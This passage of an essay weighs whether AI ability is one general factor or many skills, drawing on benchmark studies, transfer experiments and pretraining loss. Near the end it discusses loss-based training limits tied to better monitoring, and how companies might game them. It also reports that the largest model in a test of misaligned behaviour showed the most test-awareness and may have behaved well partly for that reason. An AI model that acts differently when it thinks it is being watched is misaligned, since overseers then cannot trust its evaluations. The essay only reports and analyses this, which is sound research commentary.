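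Adjusting for size or date can also remove too much. If larger networks have more of a single general capacity, adjusting for size removes some of the variation in that capacity, just as sampling only ten-year-olds hides the effect of age in the earlier school example. But larger networks could instead have room for more separate skills. The correlations with size fit both views, and we can't use an adjusted correlation to choose between them.

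Training data raises a similar problem, because developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text. A company that gathers more text, or cleans it better, will have more useful material on law, medicine and programming. Its model will improve in all three even if learning law doesn't help it with programming. This resembles Thomson's explanation of human g, with many facts and methods in place of his bonds.

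Companies also work on many abilities at the same time. They announce new models with tables of results in mathematics, coding, science and other subjects, and customers notice low scores. If a company has separate teams and data for each subject, all its scores can rise from one model to the next even if progress in one subject does not help in the others.

### Has the common factor weakened?

If companies specialise, correlations between abilities might weaken as models improve, just as they seem to be weaker among high-scoring people. Krakauer argues that this has begun to happen. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each period separately, using the benchmarks MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

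| Period | Models | Variance accounted for by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the peak to companies all using the same approach in 2023, which was to train larger networks on more text. Later, some trained models to reason at length before answering, while others concentrated on code or gave their models tools such as web search.

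The last figure in the table is too uncertain to support this account because it comes from only four models, and Krakauer says he can't test it statistically. For the third period, which had seven models, he shuffled the scores at random to destroy any real correlation, and the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle out of twenty. With four models, chance would produce shares that large more often.

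Krakauer also added the models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the first component at each step. Its share stayed above 90% throughout and ended at 93%. He argues that the early models hide the recent decline in this analysis, which is plausible because a sample that covers several years contains a strong time trend. But one number still describes these four scores very well across the whole history of the models.

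His better evidence comes from the two middle periods. With GPQA Diamond added to the other benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77%. Each period lasted about a year or less, so the time trend should matter little, but each included only seven models. With so few models, if the measured correlation between two benchmarks is 0.71, the true value could reasonably be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.95.

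Ceiling effects may also have contributed, as they can in human tests. The average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left the best models less room to differ.

Krakauer also concludes that models gain in one area partly at the expense of others, because seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were negative after he subtracted the general factor (the first component). But the subtraction itself creates most of this pattern. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights on the first component, so removing it is much like comparing each score with the model's own average. A model that is above its average on some benchmarks must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this makes the average correlation close to −0.25, and Krakauer found an average of −0.24.

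Some of the remaining correlations were positive. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, at 0.59, and primary-school arithmetic with short programming tasks, at 0.53. Krakauer interprets the first pair as reasoning and the second as carrying out procedures. But the first pair is also harder, so the split might only separate models that had already mastered the easier tests from those still improving on them.

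He gives most importance to a change in the direction of the first component, meaning the weights it gives to the benchmarks. The direction turned by 6.4 degrees when he added a single model, DeepSeek V3. That is a small angle, since two unrelated directions would be 90 degrees apart. Krakauer also found that leaving out DeepSeek V3 alone turns it by 5.6 degrees. A change that depends so much on one model is weak evidence that general ability in AI now consists of something different.

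### "Claudiness" and two possible worlds

In its essay, Epoch AI looks for differences between companies rather than between periods. The essay begins with Google's late-2025 announcement of Gemini 3, which included a table of nineteen varied benchmarks on which the model had the best results. Epoch AI asks why a new model should lead in so many subjects at once, and applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the ECI.

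The first component accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the twelve largest lay between 0.19 and 0.30, so it was close to a plain average of many benchmarks. With a few dozen benchmarks, that share of the variance corresponds to an average correlation of a little under 0.5, which is lower than in most of the other studies. The analysis may still overstate how alike the benchmarks are, because many scores were missing and Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which tends to strengthen any pattern in the known scores.

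A second component barely passed the parallel analysis. Models that scored high on it tended to do well on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, doing a simulated office job or building a factory in a video game. They tended to do poorly at understanding video and images and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The essay's author could not see what connected these results until a colleague recognized the pattern as Claude's. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

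The essay then describes two worlds that could have produced the large first component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which improves performance on everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and companies pay for all of that work. These are extreme forms of the unitary and bundle views, applied to AI.

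The two worlds would produce similar benchmark scores, and the history of AI contains examples that fit each. AlphaGo could only play Go, as one would expect in the contingent world. Later, models trained only to predict ordinary web text began to beat specialised systems at many language tasks, which fits the deep world better.

Epoch AI's analysis treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became very good at that without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. In a purely deep world, a company could not give its models a distinctive profile. But a milder unitary view allows for one. If models have a strong general ability and also benefit from practice on particular tasks, each company's models will be strongest at the tasks it trained them on most. Part of the profile also concerns vision.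 A person with poor eyesight does badly on tests that use pictures, but that isn't evidence about whether human reasoning is a single capacity.

The author finds stronger evidence in companies' heavy spending on specialised data and on reinforcement learning environments that imitate the work of particular industries. A company in a deep world would have less reason to spend this way, since improving its models at any demanding task would help in every industry. This evidence isn't decisive either. The benefits of practice in one industry might spread widely to others, and companies might still pay for more of it because it is the most direct way to improve a product.

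The difference affects forecasts even if scores on every benchmark keep rising. In a contingent world, developers could keep adding training data for new kinds of tasks, with no limit in principle, according to the essay. But "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for", so general progress would last only as long as the companies kept growing and investing. In a deep world, progress on some tasks would bring some improvement on others without extra spending. The gains from an AI system that sped up AI research would therefore spread across tasks much more cheaply in a deep world.

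The Epoch AI author suggests testing models on unusual tasks that were not in their training data and checking whether the general factor predicts their scores. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also get the most attention, so the well-known exceptions may not be typical.

Haznitrama and colleagues ran something close to this test by adapting three psychological tests for AI models. In the first, Raven's matrices, the test-taker completes a pattern. In the second, they search boxes for hidden tokens without checking the same box twice. In the third, they sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average result on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks, so even these rather unusual tasks largely followed the general factor.

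The picture version of Raven's matrices was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09, although such tests usually have high loadings in people. With so few models, the true correlation could still be moderate. The open model Qwen3-VL solved 49% of the puzzles and OpenAI's GPT-5 only 28%, while people in an earlier study averaged 81%. The models also did worse with images than with text on all three psychological tests, so the puzzles may have measured how well they could see the patterns as much as how well they could reason. Developers can avoid the uncertainty about what a model has already learned by training it on one skill and measuring what else improves.

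## Whether training a model on one skill improves others

Training experiments, unlike benchmark scores alone, can help researchers tell whether one ability is growing or developers are improving many at once. Researchers train a copy of a model on mathematics alone, then test the copy and the original on programming, medicine and conversation. Both had the same pretraining, so any difference in their programming scores comes from the mathematics training.

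Training a model on one subject changes the same network that holds everything else it has learned, so it can damage other skills, an effect called forgetting. Forgetting can hide a real benefit to those skills, because a test score shows only the net result.

Answer format can also distort the results. A program usually marks the tests by checking for the answer in a set place, such as inside a box at the end. A model fresh from pretraining may work out the right answer but write it somewhere else. A little training on any subject can teach it the format, which raises its scores in every subject even though it has learned nothing new about them.

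### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. In the imitation version, the model learned to reproduce a larger model's worked solutions, after the researchers had discarded those with wrong answers. In the reinforcement learning (RL) version, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. These were the scores, as percentages:

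| Test | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
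| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

RL raised every score. Imitation helped almost as much with competition mathematics but lowered the scores for programming, following instructions and conversation. A likely reason is that imitation pushes the model towards someone else's wording at every step, while RL makes the model's own successful answers more common and changes little else. Huan and colleagues checked this by asking both trained models to write an email resigning from a job. The original model would have ranked 14 of the RL model's word choices differently, compared with 158 of the imitation model's. Many of the 158 were words like "wait" and "alternatively", left over from working through mathematics problems.

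The table exaggerates how far the mathematics training spread. ACPBench consists of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so the starting score of 10.7% is worse than guessing. Much of the rise to 65.4% probably came from learning to answer in a form that the marking program accepts. On average, the RL model gained 9.5 points on the tests of science, programming and medicine, a little over a third of the 26 points it gained across four mathematics tests. Some of that smaller gain may also have come from learning the answer format. Even so, it is far more than people gain on dissimilar tasks from training their memory.

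Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 open models that other developers had trained to reason. Most of the models that did well at mathematics had improved little at other tasks. Those trained by reinforcement learning improved on a wider range of tasks than those trained by imitation.

### Subjects that need their own data

Pretraining text contains a lot of science and programming, which may be why mathematics training helped with them. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested a wider range of subjects. They used RL to train separate copies of a model on 3,000 problems from one of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. To limit the effect of format, they continued each run until its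 scores stopped improving, by which time every copy should have learned to follow the instructions. They also repeated the experiment with a larger model, which was better at following instructions from the start.

The model improved at mathematics, code and science when it trained on other domains. It improved very little at logic, simulation and tables unless it trained on them directly. Training on other domains helped with easier mathematics and programming tests but much less with the hardest ones.

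The researchers then trained a model on all six domains and compared it with models that other groups had trained on mathematics, or on science and mathematics. All of them started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Test | All six domains | Science and mathematics | Mathematics (two models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | 39.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 and 1.0 |
| HiTab (tables) | 74.2 | 54.4 | 50.4 and 54.1 |
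| HumanEval (code) | 82.6 | 61.1 | 58.1 and 67.4 |
| FinQA (financial tables) | 34.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 and 37.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 40.8 | 38.6 | 36.0 and 37.6 |

In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house. The mathematics models failed almost completely at these puzzles, and versions with 32 billion parameters did no better, scoring 0.5 and 1.2. Since the test gives partial credit, scores this low may mean the models often failed to format their answers correctly. But format is less likely to explain the 20-point gap on HiTab. On financial tables and science, specific training made little difference.

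Cheng and colleagues suspect that RL does different things in different domains. A model that has read a lot of mathematics may already be able to solve a problem, but not reliably, and practice at any kind of careful reasoning could make it more reliable. One way to check is to give the model many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. On competition mathematics, the smaller model did better than the version without RL when each had a few attempts, but not when each had 64. Much of the improvement therefore came from using what it had learned in pretraining. On zebra puzzles, the model trained with RL kept its lead, so it seems to have learned something new.

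This weakens the case for a single capacity. If logic practice improves mathematics only by bringing out knowledge the model already had, it will stop helping once the model uses that knowledge reliably. But the larger model stayed ahead of its untrained version on competition mathematics no matter how many attempts each had. Also, if a habit of working carefully through problems helps in several subjects, it is a general ability, though a limited one.

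Training a model on one skill can also make it worse at others. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics problems instead of a mixture, it scored 5.9 points higher on competition mathematics but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training on other domains interferes more with mathematics and science than with puzzles and logic. Mathematics and science, which improve most readily with training on other domains, may therefore also be the most easily harmed by it.

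### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Companies increasingly use models as agents, which take a series of actions and respond to the results. They train agents in environments, such as a simulated website or a copy of a spreadsheet program, where software can check whether the agent has completed its task. A new environment may require different knowledge and accept different commands.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a model in one of five environments (an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world) and tested it in the other four. Across two model sizes, scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the training environment but by only 3.3 to 3.4 points on average in the others, about 7% of the direct gain.

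The individual results behind these averages vary widely. Training with the search engine raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score in the shop from 29 to 47, because it had learned to write better queries and pick out useful details. Training in the grid world lowered the same score from 29 to 10. The grid world listed the permitted actions at every step, and the model came to rely on a list that the shop didn't provide.

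Transfer within an environment was much stronger. After the 7-billion-parameter model practised only the easier shopping tasks, its success rate on the harder ones rose from 17% to 78%. The models could also learn a second environment without losing their skill in the first. One trained in the shop and then in the crafting game still scored 86 in the shop. An AI company could therefore give a model a broad set of skills by training it in one environment at a time, even if each taught it little about the next.

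In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) first gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters some basic competence in four environments, then trained copies of it in one environment each. Each copy improved in its own environment but got worse in the other three. Training in the household environment, for example, reduced success at simulated laboratory experiments from 18% to 10%, although the two involve similar actions.

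The two studies' results conflict even for the same pair of environments. Training on household tasks raised shopping scores by about 6 points in Xi and colleagues' experiment but lowered them by about 8 in Liu and colleagues'. Transfer evidently depends on the starting model and the details of training, as well as on what the two tasks have in common.

Liu and colleagues added irrelevant information to about half of the training attempts. For example, a household task might mention a monitor showing a random shopping page. This made agents less dependent on the quirks of their training environment. Ordinary training in the shop environment reduced success at household tasks from 22% to 17%, but shop training with distractions raised it to 26%. A drop in other skills can therefore come from the training method, so it doesn't prove that the skills have nothing in common.

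*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports the most favourable result. It describes a model that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions, rather than choosing the actions itself. For reinforcement learning, the team used only data from a terminal, where users control a computer by typing commands. Scores on predicting the terminal rose by 14.2 points. Scores also rose by 11.5 points for software engineering, 11.8 for web search and 5.0 for calls to other software tools, an average gain about two-thirds as large as the gain on the terminal.

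The developers conclude that the model learned general facts about environments, such as how errors spread from one step to the next. But the gains in the other areas appeared within the first ten training steps, and the model had no earlier training in this kind of prediction. In that time, it could more easily have learned the general form of a good prediction than a broad understanding of how software behaves.

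### Whether code teaches reasoning

Many developers include a lot of code in pretraining, partly because they expect it to improve reasoning in general. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual explanation that code is more consistent and less ambiguous than ordinary language and combines simple parts into complex wholes. Earlier experiments supported the idea. In one, models reasoned best in ordinary language when code made up about a quarter of their training text.

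Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, suspected that those experiments had mixed up standalone programs with code that appears among explanations, as when someone on a question-and-answer page solves a finance problem and describes each step. They built a collection of about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), separated the two kinds of code, and trained models with and without the standalone programs, keeping the explained code in both versions.

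Training on the programs made models much better at programming but lowered their results on mathematics tests by 14% overall. Results fell most on difficult problems and only slightly on primary-school arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the benefits other researchers had credited to code came largely from explained code. If so, models learn general reasoning from examples of people reasoning, whether or not the subject is code.

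But their experiment kept the total amount of text fixed. When they removed the programs, they replaced them with more of everything else, including mathematics. The result shows that standalone code teaches less mathematics than the text that replaced it, but code could still teach some. A developer with a limited computing budget needs this comparison, but to find out whether learning to program helps with mathematics at all, researchers would have to add code without removing other text.

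Training on code after pretraining can help with mathematics. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training a Llama model by RL on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training it on 20,000 artificial problems. The artificial problems were of four kinds, such as working out a program's output or finding an input that would produce a given output. They led to better scores on two mathematics tests, even though there were fewer of them and none was a mathematics problem. Varied training may therefore improve other skills more than a larger amount of one kind of training.

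### What companies' spending shows

AI companies know more about transfer than they publish, so some observers, as in Epoch AI's essay, try to infer it from how much the companies spend on specialised training environments. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from the companies that make and use these environments for Epoch AI's newsletter. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost $300,000. Single tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

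In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that companies' spending on training models in specific skills shows how little models generalise. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use at work. If models could soon learn on the job as people do, he argues, there would be no point in teaching them Excel and web browsing in advance. Some forecasters reply that companies only need to build an AI researcher, which could then solve the problem of learning. Patel answers that an AI researcher wouldn't need to make PowerPoint slides, yet companies train models to do that too.

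He also considers the objection that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having each copy of the model learn it separately for each customer. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend on company-specific knowledge that no training environment can supply. That may be a good reason to doubt that models will soon replace whole jobs, but it provides little evidence about whether training on spreadsheets improves other skills.

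The purchases would make sense with or without transfer. Suppose an accounting environment costs $1 million and the improved model brings in $5 million from accountants. A company would buy it even if the training helped with nothing else. Transfer can increase what the company is willing to pay, if the accounting training also improves the model's legal work, or reduce it, if training on legal work has already made the model good at accounting.

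The prices are also less striking next to the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training on a single task uses about $2,400 of computing power, more than most tasks cost to buy. They also give a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. A company spending that much would pay for better tasks even if they improved its models only slightly.

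A more informative test would be whether a model trained on a hundred kinds of office work needs fewer tasks to learn the next kind than it did at the start. If intelligence is a bundle of unrelated skills, that number should stay about the same. Companies could check this in their training records. The interviews contain only indirect evidence. The founder of one company that makes training environments said that mathematics tasks transfer less well to other abilities, and a researcher recommended choosing tasks that draw on common skills.

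### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who left to start Safe Superintelligence, thinks the weakness lies in how models learn. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He wanted to explain why models that did well on difficult tests could still introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He suggested that companies design training environments with the tests in mind, so models do better on the tests than on real work.

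Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are a more extreme version of the first. Like Yudkowsky, he points out that people learn skills their ancestors never practised, such as programming. He infers that people have a better general way of learning than models do, one that machines could in principle have too.

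The second student in Sutskever's comparison was talented before the 100 hours of practice, and attempts to train people's general abilities have mostly failed. Practising one skill may therefore improve others no more in people than it does in models. Sutskever admires the ability to learn many things quickly, which is closer to a single capacity than anything these experiments trained. His view allows for an AI that improves at everything at once, but only after researchers find a better learning method.

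In Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that companies want enough variety in reinforcement learning for models to generalise, as happened in pretraining, rather than trying to cover every skill, according to *Scaling Hypothesis Holds Across Pre-Training and RL*, a summary of the interview. His example was GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned from a broad range of web text and could then continue number patterns that followed a straight line without being trained to do so. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that a later OpenAI model, o3, could work out where a photograph was taken by zooming in, reasoning about the details and doing calculations, without specific training for that task.

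If Amodei is right, training in more environments should improve performance on tasks outside them. *EnvFactory* (2026) tested this with 50, 75 and 85 environments in which models learned to use software tools. Scores on unfamiliar tool-use tasks rose with each increase, for all three model sizes. The gain from 75 to 85 environments was smaller than the gain from 50 to 75, which the paper treats as a sign of diminishing returns, but the second increase added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first. The test tasks also involved software tools, so the gains show that variety helps models use new tools, which are much closer to the training tasks than medicine is to spreadsheets.

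## Pretraining loss as a single measure of intelligence

Each reinforcement learning environment teaches a particular kind of task. Pretraining covers almost every subject people write about, but the model's only task is to predict the next token. Developers measure this with a single number, the pretraining loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using this number to compare different companies' models. He thinks it could serve as a benchmark for general intelligence. That would make most sense if better prediction improves every other ability.

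### Why predicting text might be one ability

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how loss is calculated, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gives "chocolate" 20%, its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.2, or about 1.6. If it gives "chocolate" 5%, the loss is about 3.0. The model's loss on a text, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the text's tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

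*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that a model that predicts well can also compress well. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store. For example, a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. The length of the file is the sum of these bits, so the model with the lowest loss produces the shortest file. To recover the text, the recipient runs the same model, gets the same probabilities and decodes one token at a time. The recipient therefore needs a copy of the model, which may be much larger than the text.

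Any regularity that a model learns in the text makes the compressed file shorter. A model saves bits by learning that "q" usually comes before "u", that Paris is in France, or that 17 × 3 is 51. In Sutskever's example, a detective novel stops just before the detective names the murderer, and a model has to follow the clues to predict the next word. Grammar, knowledge and reasoning therefore all improve prediction, and the improvement from each can be measured in bits.

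The skill can extend beyond text. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress other kinds of data. It reduced patches of photographs to 43% of their original size and recordings of speech to 16%. PNG, which was designed for images, reduced the patches to 59%, and FLAC, which was designed for audio, reduced the recordings to 30%. These percentages leave out the size of Chinchilla itself, which makes it impractical for storing photographs. But the results suggest that it had learned to pick up patterns in material very unlike its training text.

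Still, a single goal does not have to produce a single ability. Natural selection favors only reproductive success, yet it has produced hearts, livers and eyes, which work in different ways. Similarly, a network could predict text well with one powerful method or with many separate tricks.

### How closely loss follows test scores

If prediction is the main source of a model's abilities, models that compress text better should do better on benchmarks. Yuzhen Huang and colleagues tested this in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) with about 30 open models and 12 benchmarks. The number of bits a model needed per character of text had an almost linear relationship with its average benchmark score, with a correlation of about −0.95.

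A later paper, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), questioned whether the relationship is a straight line. It compared models on a wider range of programming tasks and languages and found that scores followed a logarithmic curve. On such a curve, going from 0.4 to 0.3 bits per character raises the score about 1.3 times as much as going from 0.5 to 0.4. A short section of the curve looks straight, which may be why Huang and colleagues saw a line. In either case, loss predicts scores well.

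Huang and colleagues also compared models' mathematics scores with how well they compressed mathematical papers, and their programming scores with how well they compressed code. A single measure could replace these separate measures only if models that predict one kind of text well also predict the others well. Smith, Richardson, Dodge and their co-authors (2023) built the Paloma benchmark to avoid assuming this. It measures loss separately in 546 domains, including individual Reddit forums and programming languages. They found that models trained only on a general web crawl predicted some domains much less consistently than others.

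Results from more recent models are more favourable to a single measure. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured the losses of 19 open models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three collections correlated strongly, although the correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker. So a model's loss on code predicts its loss on other writing fairly well. As with benchmark scores, this could be because of one ability or because developers improved their data on many subjects together.

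A lower loss also doesn't always mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity rewards justified confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose two models answer questions with two possible answers. The first always gives the right answer a probability of 60%, so it is always correct and has a loss of 0.51. The second gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions out of ten and 40% on the tenth, so it gets one in ten wrong but has a loss of only 0.10.

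### Pachocki's figures and the proposal for shared limits

In Pachocki's view, the techniques modern AI uses for specific capabilities are mostly "harnessing the intelligence coming from a much simpler and less interpretable process", which is training a compressor on a very large amount of data. This is close to the unitary view, with compression as the single capacity and everything else a way of using it. He writes that modern AI may nonetheless look from a distance like a set of techniques for specific capabilities.

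OpenAI supported the argument by publishing the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, where AI systems have since solved famous open problems. A million tokens of OpenAI's code would compress to about 179 kilobytes with GPT-3.5 and 137 with the later model. The typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with the later model.

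Only a modest change in prediction separates GPT-3.5 from a model that can do new mathematics. Pachocki connected abilities to loss by looking at which ones had appeared by the time loss reached a given level, not by deriving them from the number. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's response that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

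That uncertainty is part of his case for limits. Pachocki suggests, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), that developers agree on a first limit based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He argues that new and surprising capabilities come mainly from better compression, so a limit on loss could cover abilities that nobody has yet thought to test.

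Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki acknowledges four problems with the idea. Companies' pretraining losses are hard to compare, a loss does not correspond to any particular test of danger, later training can add abilities, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach.

The first problem arises partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 25%. If the word is one token, the loss is 1.39. If another company splits the same word into two tokens, an equally good model has the same total loss, but the average per token is 0.69. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's losses look lower. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead solves this, but companies would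 also have to test their models on the same text.

Some loss will always remain, because no model can perfectly predict a programmer's arbitrary choice of names. The minimum possible loss is unknown, so it is hard to say how large an improvement a given fall in loss represents. If the minimum for OpenAI's code is 0.65, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than half of the avoidable loss. If the minimum is 0.30, the same step removes about an eighth. Pretraining loss therefore ranks models by how well they predict a text, but it does not show how close they are to the best possible prediction.

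### Kaplan's counterexamples

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the publication and responded with Anthropic's own pretraining losses. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do.

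He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his essay, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
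| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses come from different text, so they can only be compared between models from the same company. GPT-4o and o1 predict OpenAI's code equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The three Claude models also have the same loss, but the last scores 10.5 points higher than the first.

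GPT-4.5 is a more serious problem for Pachocki's measure. It predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit set between the two models would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable.

Someone who agrees with Pachocki could answer that pretraining creates the ability and later training only makes it usable. Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies knowledge and later training gives the model access to it. Some of the gains from reinforcement learning seem to work like this, since models without it could solve many of the same competition problems when given enough attempts. On this view, GPT-4.5 had more potential than o3, but OpenAI had done less to bring it out.

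A fair test would compare models that had similar later training. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 come close, because they went through later training in the same batch. Fable has both the lower loss (0.237 against 0.243) and the higher index (179.4 against 177.4). But an unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238) and a slightly lower index (175.8). Small differences in loss evidently aren't enough to tell which model is more capable, even within one company in one year.

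Ivanov estimated how much the later stages contribute, using the same 19 open models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variance in their scores on Epoch AI's index. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their progress came from something other than lower loss. With so few models, the true share could be anywhere from 35% to 75%. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

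Kaplan's other objections are about what would happen if a limit on loss were binding. Companies could make their models' loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing the last part of pretraining, because customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would assign a probability of zero to the first Z in a text, which would make its loss infinite, though it might be brilliant in every other way. Auditors would notice that trick, but they could miss subtler ones.

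Kaplan also expects that a cap on pretraining would lead companies to apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models, which he thinks could be more dangerous. In Anthropic's automated tests of four models from the same batch, the score for misaligned behaviour fell with each larger model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. According to 机器之心, he sees this as preliminary evidence that models with stronger pretraining generalise better from training in good behaviour. If so, pretraining loss affects how well a model generalises from later training as well as what it already knows. However, Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well partly for that reason.

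### Loss speeds up and the index does not

METR found a further mismatch between loss and Epoch AI's index when it compared how they changed over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, which is 7.1 times faster. Other fits put the speedup at four to ten times. Epoch AI's index shows no comparable acceleration. If loss measured the one thing that benchmark scores depend on, one would expect the index to have accelerated too.

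Part of the acceleration might come from how loss was measured. OpenAI's sample of code is small, and newer models have had more training on code, which could lower their loss on code more than on other text. Toby Ord has raised concerns of this kind. Ivanov's results are some evidence against the explanation based on training, because open models ranked similarly on code and on web text. Don't Worry About the Vase also notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the graph may not correct for this. An uncorrected change would affect the earlier part of the trend but not the steep fall in 2026.

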